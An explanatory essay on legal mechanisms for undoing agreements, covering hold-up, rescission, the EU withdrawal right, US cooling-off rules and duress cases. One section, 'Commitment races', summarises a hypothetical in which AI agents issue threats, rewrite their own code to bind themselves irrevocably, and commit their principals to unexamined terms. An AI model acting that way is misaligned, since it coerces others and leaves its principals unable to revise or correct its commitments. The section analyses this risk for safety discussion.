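# How law keeps agreements undoable, and what could carry over to agreements between AI agents

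## Why agreements bind and why some can be undone

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Legal systems start from the rule that parties must keep their agreements (*pacta sunt servanda*) and then make exceptions. European consumers can cancel many purchases soon after making them. A person who signed a contract under threat may set it aside, a state may leave many treaties after giving notice, and most constitutions include a procedure for amending them. Agreements like these are revisable, meaning a party or an authority can later cancel, change or leave them by a known procedure.

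If someone can drop a promise at any moment, the other side has little reason to act on it. Letting people undo agreements to correct mistakes therefore tends to make promises less credible, and lawyers have long argued over how much credibility to give up. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as making agreements, with little or no supervision. Some researchers fear that an early system will bind itself, or the people it acts for, before anyone has thought enough about the commitment.

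### What binding achieves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021) traces the economic account of contract to David Hume's observation that people would gain from signs by which they could give each other "security of our conduct". *Economic Analysis of Contract Law* (Shavell 2003) gives three reasons why parties want a court to enforce such commitments. Without enforcement, a borrower could keep the loan and an insurer could keep the premiums, so nobody would lend or buy insurance. A seller might drop a job for a better opportunity, even if the buyer valued the work at more than it cost. And the parties could not fix a price in advance, which would leave whoever spent money first exposed.

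Economists call this exposure the hold-up problem: one side demands better terms after the other has spent money it cannot recover. Shavell's example is a custom desk that costs $700 to make and is worth $1,000 to the buyer. Nobody else wants the finished desk, so the buyer may push the price down to $500. A carpenter who expects this won't make the desk, although any price between $700 and $1,000 would have left both better off. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) credits the economist Oliver Williamson with using hold-up to explain why firms do some things in-house. When contracts are incomplete, an investment worth much less in other uses is vulnerable in a market, and the investor may make it only inside the firm.

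Lawyers call such spending reliance, a word that covers any outlay or action resting on the expectation that the other side will keep the agreement. A restaurateur who trusts the builder to finish hires staff, trains them and advertises the opening, and the building contract is worth more as a result. (Enforcement can also produce too much reliance, as Shavell points out, so more is not always better.)

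### One sale under four rules

Binding agreements can also hurt a party who learns something after signing. For example, a supplier agrees to provide an item for 75 and must spend 60 on equipment that is useless elsewhere. The item is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20 to the buyer, who finds out which after signing but before the supplier spends the 60. The work is worth doing only if the item is worth 100, which creates a gain of 40. The two can therefore share an average gain of at most 20.

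If the price of 75 has no legal force, the two settle the real price after the outlay. By then the 60 is gone whatever happens, and two equally strong bargainers would split the 100 evenly. The supplier expects 50 for something that cost 60, and refuses. (This does depend on the even split. A supplier tough enough to get more than 60 would go ahead.)

Making the agreement fully binding from signature removes the hold-up, but the buyer then pays 75 in either case for something worth 60 on average. The supplier expects to gain 15 and the buyer expects to lose 15, so this time the buyer refuses. The gain and loss cancel out because half the time the supplier spends 60 to make something worth 20.

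Suppose the buyer can instead cancel freely until the supplier spends the money. If the buyer learns that the item is worth 20, they cancel and nobody loses anything. If they learn that it is worth 100, they stay and gain 25, while the supplier gains 15. Averaged over both cases, the buyer expects 12.5 and the supplier 7.5, which add up to the full expected gain of 20. The supplier does worse than under full binding, but the buyer would not have signed that contract. The price can also be adjusted, since any price between 60 and 100 gives both sides an expected gain.

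If the buyer can still cancel after the supplier has spent money on the order, the hold-up problem returns. The buyer can wait until the supplier has spent the 60, cancel, and then offer 50. The supplier foresees this and refuses the original agreement.

The sale therefore works only if the buyer learns the item's value first, the exit closes next, and the supplier spends last. If the buyer learned the value only after the supplier had spent the money, no exit rule could help, because the item would be worth 60 on average and cost 60.

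Some rules of commercial law follow the same order. The *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* (UNIDROIT, 2016) is a model code from an intergovernmental institute that works to harmonise private law. It normally lets a party revoke an offer until the other side sends an acceptance, but not if the other side reasonably took the offer as irrevocable and acted on it. It also removes one ground for cancelling a contract over a mistake once the other party has reasonably acted in reliance on the contract. *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (Ben-Shahar and Posner, 2011) presents an economic model of the trade-off in retail, where a right to return goods lets buyers learn about them but leaves sellers with goods that have lost value.

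Where bargaining is easy, the parties have other ways to make the sale acceptable to both. Under full binding, a buyer who learns that the item is worth 20 stands to lose 55, while the supplier stands to gain only 15. Both would prefer that the buyer pay some amount in between to be released. A buyer who expects to pay less than 25 for that release will sign at the original price. If the two would split the difference and settle on 35, the buyer expects to lose 5 overall and refuses to sign. At a lower price of 60, if they would again split the difference on the release, each side expects to gain 10.

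Shavell regards renegotiation of this kind as a substitute for a more detailed contract, but explains why it may fail. One party may have to decide immediately when the other cannot be reached. Each may know things the other does not, which can make talks break down. The decision that caused the problem may also be irreversible.

The parties' freedom to release each other can also weaken a contract before they use it. Shavell describes a farmer whose pay depends on the crop, which gives him a reason to work hard. Once he has sown, his effort can no longer change, and both he and the landowner would gain by fixing his pay so that he no longer bears the risk of bad weather. But if he expects that renegotiation, he has less reason to work hard in the first place. Both would do better if they could rule out renegotiation from the start, but courts do not ordinarily let parties do that.

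### Three reasons for letting a party out

Under UNIDROIT's Principles, a valid contract is binding, and the parties can change or end it only as its terms provide, by agreement, or on grounds the Principles recognise. Release by agreement needs little justification because both parties want it. Releasing one party against the other's wishes needs more, and the possible justifications are that the party's assent was defective, that there are new facts, or that the party's values have changed.

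Defective assent is the least controversial reason for undoing an agreement. The case for holding people to their choices is much weaker if they did not choose freely or did not know what they were choosing. UNIDROIT's grounds are mistake, fraud, an unjustified threat, and "gross disparity", where the contract unjustifiably gave one side an excessive advantage. Mistake has the most conditions. The error must concern facts or law as they stood at signing, and must be serious enough that a reasonable person would have refused the contract or insisted on materially different terms. A party who was grossly negligent, or who took on the risk of being wrong, gets no relief. Parties may also contract out of the rules on mistake, but not of those on fraud, threat or gross disparity.

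Undoing an agreement because of new facts is harder to justify, because a fixed price is largely meant to settle in advance who bears a change in costs. The argument for relief starts from what contracts leave out. In Shavell's analysis, parties tend to omit a term whenever *pl* is less than *c*, where *p* is the probability of the contingency it covers, *l* is their joint loss if that happens without the term, and *c* is the cost of writing it. For example, a couple and their wedding photographer do not spend fifteen minutes agreeing on what happens if he has a car accident on the way. If something like that does happen, excusing him may well be what all of them would have written.

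UNIDROIT's exception for hardship is narrow. Events must fundamentally alter the balance of the contract, and the disadvantaged party must not have been able to control them or reasonably take them into account, nor have assumed the risk of them. Even then, the party may at first only request renegotiation, and the request does not by itself entitle it to stop performing. If the talks fail, a court may end the contract or adapt it. Common-law courts also excuse performance only in exceptional circumstances. In *Alcoa v. Essex* (1980), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a leading case, the unexpected costs exceeded $50 million.

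Changed values are the most disputed reason for undoing an agreement. A person may learn nothing new about a bargain but stop wanting it because they have given up the career, relationship or belief it served. In the chapter *Personal Autonomy and Change of Mind in Promise and in Contract*, the legal philosopher Dori Kimel asked whether the power to bind oneself is as good for autonomy as most theorists of promising assume, and set out to defend promising. He argued that autonomy matters most in weighty and lasting choices, which promises support, and less in spontaneous reversals. A promisor can also limit the burden in advance by promising only to try or by attaching conditions. And since people mostly make promises within relationships, the person who received the promise often has a duty to release the promisor when it turns out badly.

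In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Aditi Bagchi (2018) finds all three defences inadequate. She argues that the first rests on a doubtful view of what people change their minds about, since they revise life plans as well as whims. Hedging does not help a promisor who had no doubts at the time, and it lets the earlier self decide how much freedom the later self will have. (A promise to do something "unless I change my mind" commits the promisor to nothing.) The duty of release covers bad luck and new information, but it hardly extends to a promisor who has become a different sort of person, least of all one who no longer values the promisee. Bagchi thinks Kimel protects only changes of mind about promises that turn out to be bad.

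Her own argument rests on what she calls persistent agency, meaning that people continue to form reasons for action after they make a commitment. Their knowledge is limited and their reasoning imperfect, so they should expect some of their present values to be wrong and keep revising them. Someone who refused to do so would be a "mere vessel" for a conception of the good that a former self had worked out. Agency therefore makes it valuable both to bind oneself and to reconsider.

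In Bagchi's view, promises can still have force, and people can make many or few depending on how much they value constancy. Contracts are different because hardly anyone in a market economy can avoid them and the state enforces them by coercion. She argues that a liberal state must justify this enforcement by the interests of others, such as a partner who has relied on the deal, rather than by the value of a person's own constancy. She finds several existing doctrines consistent with this view. The disappointed party must take reasonable steps to limit its own losses, damages usually fall short of the full loss, and bankruptcy offers a way out of debts. She does not claim that judges had any theory of the person in mind when they made these rules.

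Bagchi's reading may be a little unfair to Kimel. Robin Kar, who reviewed her chapter in 2016 for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, quotes Kimel as accepting that some past choices are, in a profound sense, "no longer hers", and that a person who clings to them is no model of autonomy. Bagchi and Kimel seem to disagree mainly about whether the practice of promising can make room for such changes, and less about whether the changes matter. Kar also raises the difficulty that, if changing one's mind deserves so much protection, courts could limit damages to what the other side spent in reliance, which would leave nobody worse off than before the contract. He answers that strangers in a market often will not act on a promise unless the law assures them of performance or its market value. That is a strong reason for courts to keep enforcing contracts firmly, and Bagchi's theory can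 accept it because it concerns what other people need.

The supplier in the example has no reason to care whether the buyer's valuation fell to 20 because of news or a change of heart. Either way, the supplier loses the 60 only if the buyer leaves after the outlay. A court would also struggle to tell the two causes apart. Shavell observes that a contract excusing a photographer with a stomach ache would not work, because any photographer who wanted to get out would claim to have one. A sincere change of values is at least as hard to verify. If the law is to allow for it, the practical way is to let people leave without giving a reason and protect the other side with a deadline or a required payment.

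### Void and voidable, rescission and termination

A void agreement never had legal effect, and no one has to act to make it void. Under UNIDROIT's Principles, for example, a contract whose validity depends on a public permission is void if the authority refuses. A voidable agreement stands unless the protected party sets it aside. A fraud victim who still thinks the bargain is a good one can keep it, but the fraudster can't choose to set it aside. To set the contract aside, the victim must give notice within a reasonable time after learning the facts or becoming free to act. The victim loses this right by confirming the contract once that period has begun.

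Rescission undoes a contract from the start, and each side returns what it received. UNIDROIT calls this avoidance, and usage differs between legal systems. Termination ends an agreement for the future and leaves in place what the parties have already done. For instance, either party can terminate a contract of indefinite length by giving reasonable notice.

Rescission may not fully restore a party who has relied on the contract. If the buyer rescinds after the supplier has spent 60 on equipment, the supplier returns the price and takes back the item. Restitution requires each side to give back what it received, so it does not cover the 60, which went to the equipment seller and not to the buyer. Under the Principles, a party who knew or ought to have known of the ground for avoidance must pay damages that put the other party where it would have been without the contract. If the buyer had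 no reason to know of the ground, the supplier gets nothing under that rule.

### Commitment races

In the example, the buyer can decline to sign and lose only the deal. In his 2019 essay *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, described a situation in which waiting is dangerous. The essay uses "commitment" broadly to mean an act that makes it impossible for an agent to choose otherwise later, or leaves the agent worse off if it does.

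The argument concerns "consequentialists" in a narrow sense, agents that choose solely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating. It will itself give in to a credible threat unless it fears for its reputation, and when the stakes are high enough, it may give in despite that fear. Whoever commits first can then dictate terms, as in the game of chicken, where the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore gains by binding itself before the others do, and all of them bind themselves too early. An agent is late if it already knows of the other's commitment when it makes its own choice, so the agent that commits "first" need not be the one that commits earlier in time.

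Kokotajlo's main example has two AGIs (AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level) that each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have obtained. If there are 100 units to share and one side can use no more than 50, the Nash solution gives 50 to each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about 67 to the side that could use everything and 33 to the other. When the two systems meet years later, each may see the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and neither can back down.

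Kokotajlo argues that even systems clever enough to do this might not see the disaster coming, because the pressure to commit early acts on them before they have done the thinking that would make them wise. He also expects machines to bind themselves more easily than people, since an AI may only have to change its code, while people can rarely make a lifelong commitment at will. He says he once resolved to be "updateless" (roughly, to keep to the policy that looked best in advance, whatever he learned later) and is now glad that he could not actually commit to anything.

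This is an argument with illustrations, and Kokotajlo writes that he is not certain the problem is a big one, though a later note on the essay calls it one of the most important things to think about. The argument depends heavily on its narrow definition of the agents. An agent that refused to reward threats because of where they came from would remove much of the first mover's advantage. But a policy of resisting threats is also a commitment, and the two AGIs in the example end up at war over such policies.

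A procedure for undoing commitments could help agents that a race has pushed into binding themselves in ignorance, but an agent under pressure has a reason to refuse it, because committing first is an advantage only when nobody can undo the commitment. There may also be nobody to grant a release. A contract has a second party who can agree to one, and usually a court, whereas an agent that rewrites its own code can bind itself alone. If the agent acts for a principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf it makes agreements), the principal may have to live with terms that neither of them had thought through. The sale worked when the buyer could back out until it had learned more, and that option ended before the supplier spent money. For AI agents, the same timing would require each side to avoid relying on the agreement or making threats until the other had finished thinking.

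## The consumer's right to withdraw within a fixed period

A cooling-off period is a fixed time after signing in which a party may cancel without giving a reason, so no court has to judge whether a change of mind was sincere. The main European example is the EU's Consumer Rights Directive (*Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2011), which gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most purchases they make online, by phone or at their own front door.

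### Fourteen days in the European Union

The right belongs to people who buy for purposes outside their trade or profession. It covers distance contracts, which buyer and trader conclude without meeting, and off-premises contracts, such as a sale in the buyer's home or on an excursion organised by the trader. Someone who buys in an ordinary shop has no such right. The directive does not cover gambling, healthcare or sales of land, and member states may exempt off-premises sales of up to €50.

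According to the directive's recitals, distance buyers have the right to withdraw because they cannot see the goods before agreeing to buy them, and off-premises buyers have it because they may be surprised or under psychological pressure.

For services, the 14 days run from the day the contract is concluded. For goods, the period runs from the day the buyer receives them, or receives the last item if one order arrives in parts. The day of delivery does not count, so someone who receives a coat on 1 March can normally withdraw until the end of 15 March. They can also withdraw before the coat arrives. The buyer can withdraw with any clear statement sent before the deadline, but has to be able to prove it was sent in time.

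If the trader fails to tell the buyer about the right to withdraw, the withdrawal period ends 12 months after the original 14 days. If the trader supplies the information late but within those 12 months, the buyer has 14 days from receiving it to withdraw. Under earlier European law the extension could last indefinitely, and legislators introduced the limit for legal certainty.

After a withdrawal, the trader must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery within 14 days, but can hold the money until the goods come back or the buyer proves they have been sent. The buyer pays the return postage unless the trader agreed to pay it or failed to tell the buyer about it. The buyer must also compensate the trader for any value the goods lost through more handling than a shop would allow. For example, a buyer who wears a garment, rather than just trying it on, can still withdraw but must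 pay for the loss in value. The buyer owes nothing for lost value if the trader never gave notice of the right to withdraw.

A buyer cannot return a service they have already used. If they expressly asked for the service to start during the 14-day withdrawal period and then withdraw, they pay for the share they received. Leaving a one-year, €365 service after ten days would cost €10. Withdrawal from a service contract is therefore more like termination, while withdrawal from a purchase of goods works much like rescission.

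Consumers cannot waive the right, and a contract term that restricts it does not bind them. If they could waive it, a doorstep seller would ask them to sign a waiver along with the contract.

### The withdrawal button

EU Directive 2023/2673 requires traders to provide an online withdrawal function for contracts that consumers conclude through a website or an app, if the consumer has a right to withdraw. The function must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, be easy to find, and stay available throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer gives a name, identifies the contract and then presses a second button to confirm, which guards against accidental withdrawals. The trader must then send an acknowledgement showing the date and time.

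EU law requires online sellers to offer a withdrawal function, because legislators wanted leaving a contract to be as easy as entering it. De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* says the requirement has applied since 19 June 2026 and covers financial firms as well as sellers of ordinary goods. Buyers can still withdraw by form or e-mail, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*. Because the requirement comes from a directive, each member state has to write it into national law. Germany timed its act for 19 June 2026, but Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported before the deadline that Belgium had not yet changed its law. The European Commission has until 31 July 2030 to report on how the function is working.

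### Where the right stops

In the earlier example of the supplier and the buyer, the period for withdrawing had to end before the supplier spent money it could not recover. Most online shops can resell returned goods, so they can allow withdrawal even after delivery. The directive's exceptions mostly concern sales where the trader cannot resell what is returned, or where the buyer could use withdrawal to gamble at the trader's expense.

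Goods made to the buyer's specifications are the clearest exception to the right to withdraw. Tailor-made curtains fit one set of windows, so the trader would struggle to resell them. Food that spoils quickly may be worthless by the time the trader gets it back. There are also sealed goods that a trader cannot resell for health or hygiene reasons once the buyer has opened them. Some goods mix inseparably with others after delivery, as heating oil does with the oil already in the tank.

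Other goods are excluded because the buyer could use them and then return them. Someone who unseals a film or a computer program may have watched or copied it, and someone who returns a newspaper has probably read it. Newspaper subscriptions do carry the right. The right also ends once a trader has fully performed a service. If the consumer is paying, this applies only if they agreed to the service starting before the withdrawal period ended and acknowledged that they would lose the right.

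Digital content follows a similar rule, except that the buyer loses the right to withdraw as soon as the supply begins. For paid content, this happens only if the buyer expressly consents to an immediate start and acknowledges that it ends the right, and the trader provides a confirmation. If any of these steps is missing, the buyer can withdraw and pay nothing for what they have already received. The trader can avoid this loss by asking first or by waiting 14 days before beginning the supply.

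Hotel rooms, hire cars, catering and leisure events booked for a specific date are also exempt, because the trader sets capacity aside and may not find another customer in time. A householder who calls a plumber to an emergency cannot withdraw from the repair either, because the repair is hard to undo and the visit was no surprise. If the plumber uses the visit to sell something else, the householder can withdraw from that purchase.

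The exception for prices that move with financial markets exists to stop buyers from betting on those prices without risk. Suppose a dealer sells a gold coin for its current value of €1,000, and in two weeks it is equally likely to be worth €1,100 or €900. A buyer with a right to withdraw keeps the coin if it rises in value and returns it if it falls. Ignoring postage, the buyer expects to gain €50 and the dealer expects to lose €50. The buyer has in effect received a put option, a right to sell something at a fixed price, which investors normally pay for.

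Charging more for the coin does not solve this. At €1,050, the buyer still keeps it only if it rises to €1,100, and the dealer still expects to lose €25. The dealer breaks even at €1,100, but at that price someone buying the coin as an investment has nothing to gain. Letting the dealer keep a fee after a withdrawal would solve the problem, but the directive does not allow it. The 2023 directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from many financial contracts made at a distance, but it also excludes currencies, shares, futures and options.

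Wine futures are exempt from the right to withdraw. The buyer fixes a price for wine that may stay unbottled for more than a year, as the wine magazine Decanter explained when the exemption came in. The 14-day withdrawal period for goods starts at delivery, so a buyer with the right to withdraw could watch the market for all that time before deciding whether to keep the wine. Public auctions are also exempt, provided people can attend in person. A winning bidder who could withdraw would be bidding without risk, and the other bidders might have left by the time the winner withdrew.

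Member states may remove some of these exceptions, including those for custom-made goods and market-linked prices, when the trader came to the buyer's home uninvited or sold on an organised excursion. For these sales, they may also extend the withdrawal period to 30 days. A legislature can therefore let the buyer withdraw even when the trader cannot resell the goods, by making the trader bear the loss, so the usual exceptions are partly a judgment about who should bear it.

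### Three days in the United States

American law gives buyers fewer rights to withdraw and less time to use them. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made away from the seller's usual place of business. These include door-to-door sales of more than $25 and sales at trade shows, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. The seller must tell the buyer about the right orally and in writing.

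The Truth in Lending Act gives people who borrow against the home they live in, for example to refinance a mortgage, three business days to cancel. This right does not cover a loan to buy the home. The period starts once the borrower has signed and has received the main disclosures and a notice of the right. Federal rules normally bar the lender from paying out the money until the period is over, so the right to cancel ends before the lender takes much risk. European consumer law, by contrast, generally lets both sides carry out the contract during its 14-day withdrawal period.

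If the lender leaves out the required documents, the borrower can rescind for up to three years, or until they sell the home. The Supreme Court decided in *Jesinoski v. Countrywide Home Loans* (2015) what a borrower has to do within that time. Larry and Cheryle Jesinoski refinanced their home in February 2007 with a $611,000 loan. Exactly three years later, they wrote that they were rescinding, saying they had not received the required disclosures. The lender refused, and they sued about a year after sending the letter. The lower courts ruled that they should have sued within the three years.

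The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Under the Act, a borrower rescinds by notifying the lender, and the Court found no separate rule for cases where the lender disputes the right. The Court also rejected the lender's argument that a borrower must first offer to repay the loan, as the common law traditionally required for rescission, because Congress had dropped this condition. Under the Act, the lender has 20 days after the notice to return what the borrower has paid and release its claim on the home. The borrower's duty to repay the loan comes after that, unless a court changes the sequence.

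A borrower who rescinds does not owe interest or other finance charges, so after three years the loan has in effect been free. This gives lenders a strong reason to hand over the right papers. But a borrower may also rescind mainly for the refund, rather than because better disclosure would have changed their mind.

### Whether the law should require the right

Many American shops accept returns even though the law does not require it. Ben-Shahar and Posner start from this fact and use a model to weigh what buyers learn against what sellers lose.

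Suppose a coat sells for €100 and is worth €50 to the seller after a return. If the seller gives no refunds, a buyer who finds the coat worth only €10 keeps it, although it is worth €40 more to the seller. If the seller gives full refunds, a buyer who finds it worth €70 returns it, although it is worth €20 less to the seller. A refund of €50 would avoid both losses, because buyers would return the coat only when it was worth more to the seller than to them. European law requires a full refund, minus postage and any loss in value from excessive handling. This prevents buyers from being stuck with goods that are worth more to the seller, but it also leads many to return goods that are worth more to them than to the seller.

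Ben-Shahar and Posner conclude that the right is plausible at least as a default rule, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise. They see an early version of it in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). In that case, an American appeals court enforced licence terms inside a software box against the buyer, partly because he could have returned the software after reading them.

In *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011), Eidenmüller objects that the model covers only one reason for the right, the buyer's uncertainty about value. He thinks the case for making the right compulsory depends on what went wrong when the buyer agreed.

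In distance selling, he argues, the buyer lacks information. People who cannot judge quality in advance will pay only an average price, which drives better sellers out of the market. Good sellers can prevent this by offering returns, which cost them little because few of their customers will use them. *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* similarly argues that generous cancellation terms make a seller's advice more believable, because the seller loses money when a disappointed customer leaves. Letting buyers withdraw can therefore make sellers more credible, even though it weakens the buyers' own promises.

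Eidenmüller therefore opposes a compulsory right for distance sales. All customers pay for returns through higher prices, but a German study he cites found that 10% of customers made 40% of the withdrawals. He would instead require sellers to offer two prices, one with the right and a slightly lower one without it. He also rejects a default rule, because he expects many sellers to remove the right in their standard terms. Under his proposal, though, frequent returners may be the keenest to buy the right, which would push up its price and might drive away people who wanted it only as insurance.

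Doorstep sales are different because pressure that distorts the decision to buy would also distort the decision to pay for a right to withdraw. Eidenmüller accepts a compulsory right for these sales, but not for every contract made away from a shop, since sales staff in shops use pressure too. He is more hesitant about complicated products such as loans, life insurance and timeshares, because a person who does not understand a loan when signing may understand it no better two weeks later. He still accepts a compulsory right for these contracts, mainly because mistakes can be costly, sellers often apply pressure as well, and the buyer can use the time to ask for advice.

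### How often people cancel

Eidenmüller also collected figures on how many buyers use the right to withdraw. The figures come from different sources and are not strictly comparable, but the rates for doorstep and distance sales differ widely.

| Type of sale | Share cancelled |
|---|---|
| Doorstep, Germany, rights that sellers offered voluntarily before the law required them | about 1.8% |
| Doorstep, Britain, 2003 survey | about 6% |
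| Distance, Germany, 1998 | 24.2% |
| Distance, Germany, 2004 | 35.0% |
| Distance, Germany, 2010 survey of 385 retailers | from 12.8% (gifts) to 28.5% (shoes and clothing) |

Consumers seem to use the right to withdraw most when it lets them try something on. They use it much less after a doorstep sale, where the law is meant to protect them from pressure.

*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) surveyed American businesses that must give customers three days to cancel, and they similarly reported that few customers do. Buyers who were told about the right aloud as well as in writing were more likely to use it. The survey relied on sellers' reports, and sellers who explain the right aloud may differ from others in other ways. Still, the result suggests that some buyers keep a purchase because they didn't take in the written notice. A British study that Eidenmüller cites found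 that 34% of consumers thought they had more rights when buying in a local shop than on the doorstep, when the reverse is true.

The right may help consumers even if few of them cancel. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern said that sellers might be offering better deals because they know customers can cancel. He added that the right costs a business little more than some paper when the customer does not cancel. The right might also do no good, and counting cancellations cannot settle the question, because the figures leave out sellers who give up a dishonest pitch. Settling it would require comparing similar sales with and without the right, looking at what people bought and whether they were later glad of it.

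### Whether delay improves decisions

The evidence that waiting by itself leads to better decisions is weak. Eidenmüller suggests that buyers often defend a choice once they have made it, and mainly notice what supports it. They may also value something more because they own it. If so, two weeks with a bad purchase could make someone less likely to return it.

Harrison's Australian study, *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, similarly reported that people offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. This suggests that a direct question may be more effective than time alone.

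A law could cancel every contract at the end of the withdrawal period unless the buyer confirmed it. Eidenmüller considered this rule and rejected it, because most buyers would confirm, so it would add work to many sound contracts, and because it would make it easier to borrow goods for two weeks for free. German retailers already complained of customers who returned wedding dresses after the wedding. These objections are weaker for rare, high-stakes agreements, where one more confirmation takes little effort compared with the harm a mistake could do.

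*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) reports a large internet experiment that tested delay more directly, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects, and if the offer is rejected, both get nothing. People often reject unfair offers even though accepting would leave them better off, and the experiment tested whether they would do so less often after a 24-hour cooling-off period.

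The effect of the 24-hour cooling-off period depended on the stakes. When people played for lottery tickets with several large prizes, which the experimenters used to imitate high stakes, they rejected unfair offers less often to begin with, and the cooling-off period reduced rejections further. When they played for cash, they rejected more offers and still did so after the 24 hours. The difference between lottery and cash was especially large among people with lower cognitive abilities.

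The cash result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reject unfair offers only in a moment of anger. Some may have thought about it for a day and still preferred to punish a stingy proposer, which is not obviously a mistake. The experiment also measured whether time makes people more willing to accept a deal, whereas a cooling-off period is meant to help consumers leave one. The experiment does show that the same delay can change decisions in one setting but not in another, which matters for proposals to make AI agents wait before their commitments bind. The stronger argument for the consumer's 14 days is that buyers can use the time to do things like try on a coat or ask someone else about a loan.

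## Agreements made under threat or on grossly unfair terms

A cooling-off period does little for someone who signs under a threat, because the threat may outlast it. Courts examine such agreements afterwards, looking at how one side got the other to sign. Duress is an improper threat that leaves a party no reasonable alternative to agreeing. Unconscionability is a ground for refusing to enforce a bargain that is grossly unfair in how the parties made it, its terms, or both.

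### The fishermen at Pyramid Harbor

In the spring of 1900, a group of sailors and fishermen in San Francisco agreed to work a season in Alaska for the Alaska Packers' Association, a salmon canning company. The company promised some of them $50 and others $60, plus two cents for each red salmon they helped to catch. On 19 May, soon after starting work at Pyramid Harbor, the men stopped work together and said they would go home unless the company paid them $100 each. The company had about $150,000 invested in a cannery there. The harbour was remote, the short season was just opening, and the company could not find anyone to replace the men.

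The superintendent argued with the men for several days. On 22 May he had a clerk copy out the contracts with $100 in place of the old sums. He told the men he had no authority to change their pay, but they signed. When they returned to San Francisco at the end of the season, the company paid them only what it had first promised.

The men sued and won at trial. The judge thought the company could forgive the breach and make a new deal, which gave the men reasonable pay and let the company use its cannery. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Alaska Packers' Ass'n v. Domenico* (1902). It assumed that the superintendent had authority, but held that the promise of $100 lacked consideration (what one side gives in exchange for the other's promise) because the men had offered only the work they already owed.

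This is the hold-up problem again, because the company could not recover what it had spent on the cannery. But a rule about consideration is a poor remedy. It would also defeat a pay rise that an employer gladly granted when the work turned out to be harder than expected, and the men might have got round it by agreeing to some small extra duty. American law has since relaxed the requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some changes merchants make to their contracts now bind without fresh consideration. Courts now look at the threat itself to separate extortion from honest renegotiation.

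### Which threats are improper

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981), a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 175, a party can set a contract aside if the other side's improper threat induced them to agree and left them no reasonable alternative. The contract is voidable. (If someone physically forces another person's hand across the page, there is no contract at all.)

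The improper threats listed in Section 176 include threats to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as defamation), to have someone prosecuted, and to sue in bad faith. A threat is also improper if it breaches the duty of good faith under an existing contract with the victim, which probably describes what the fishermen did. Other threats are improper only if the resulting terms are unfair, such as a threat to do something that would hurt the victim without much benefiting the person making the threat.

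A claim of duress can fail because the party had a reasonable alternative to agreeing. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) describes American cases that failed because the party could have borrowed elsewhere, gone to court or talked to a lawyer before signing. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), by contrast, a supplier got higher prices by threatening to stop deliveries that its customer needed for a government contract. New York's highest court found duress because any delay would have put that contract at risk.

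English law allows fewer agreements to be undone when the threat was to do something lawful. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel was a travel agent that sold almost nothing except the airline's tickets to and from Pakistan. Several agents claimed that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their contract. It was entitled to do both. The airline then offered a new contract that waived Times Travel's claims to the commission, but refused to let one of Times Travel's directors take a draft away for legal advice. Facing ruin, Times Travel signed.

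A claimant in England must show that the pressure was illegitimate, that it caused the agreement, and that there was no reasonable alternative. Only the first point was disputed, and Times Travel lost on it. Lord Hodge, writing for four of the five judges, found that English courts had accepted duress by lawful acts in only two situations. In the first, a person uses their knowledge of a crime by the victim or the victim's close relative to get something from the victim. In the second, a person facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position and make them drop the claim.

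The second situation arose in a 2012 case about a ship called the *Cenk K*. The owners broke their contract by hiring the ship to someone else, but promised the customer a substitute and full compensation, so the customer did not look for another ship. When time had almost run out, the owners offered a late substitute on condition that the customer gave up all claims. Times Travel had also waived a claim because it had no alternative, but UK Supreme Court judges distinguished its case on the ground that the airline had only used rights its contract gave it.

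Lord Burrows reached the same result for a different reason. He would find duress if the threatening party had deliberately created or increased the victim's vulnerability and did not genuinely believe in its own claim or defence. The airline did believe it owed nothing, so he found no duress. Lord Hodge would not have found duress even if the airline had acted in bad faith. English law has no general duty of good faith in contracting and no doctrine of unequal bargaining power, and he thought Parliament rather than judges should regulate such inequality. The narrow rule leaves some victims of ugly conduct without a remedy, but businesses can rely more safely on what they sign.

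### When the victim would rather be bound

A threat that extracts a promise pays only if the promise is worth something. A fisherman on $50 who gets a promise of $100 gains $50 if a court will enforce it. If there is only a one in ten chance of that, his threat is worth $5 on average, and he risks his wages by making it. The company can meanwhile agree, get its fish canned and refuse to pay later. Knowing this, it has less to fear when it builds the cannery. (The rule is weaker against someone who demands cash, since the victim then has to find them and get the money back.)

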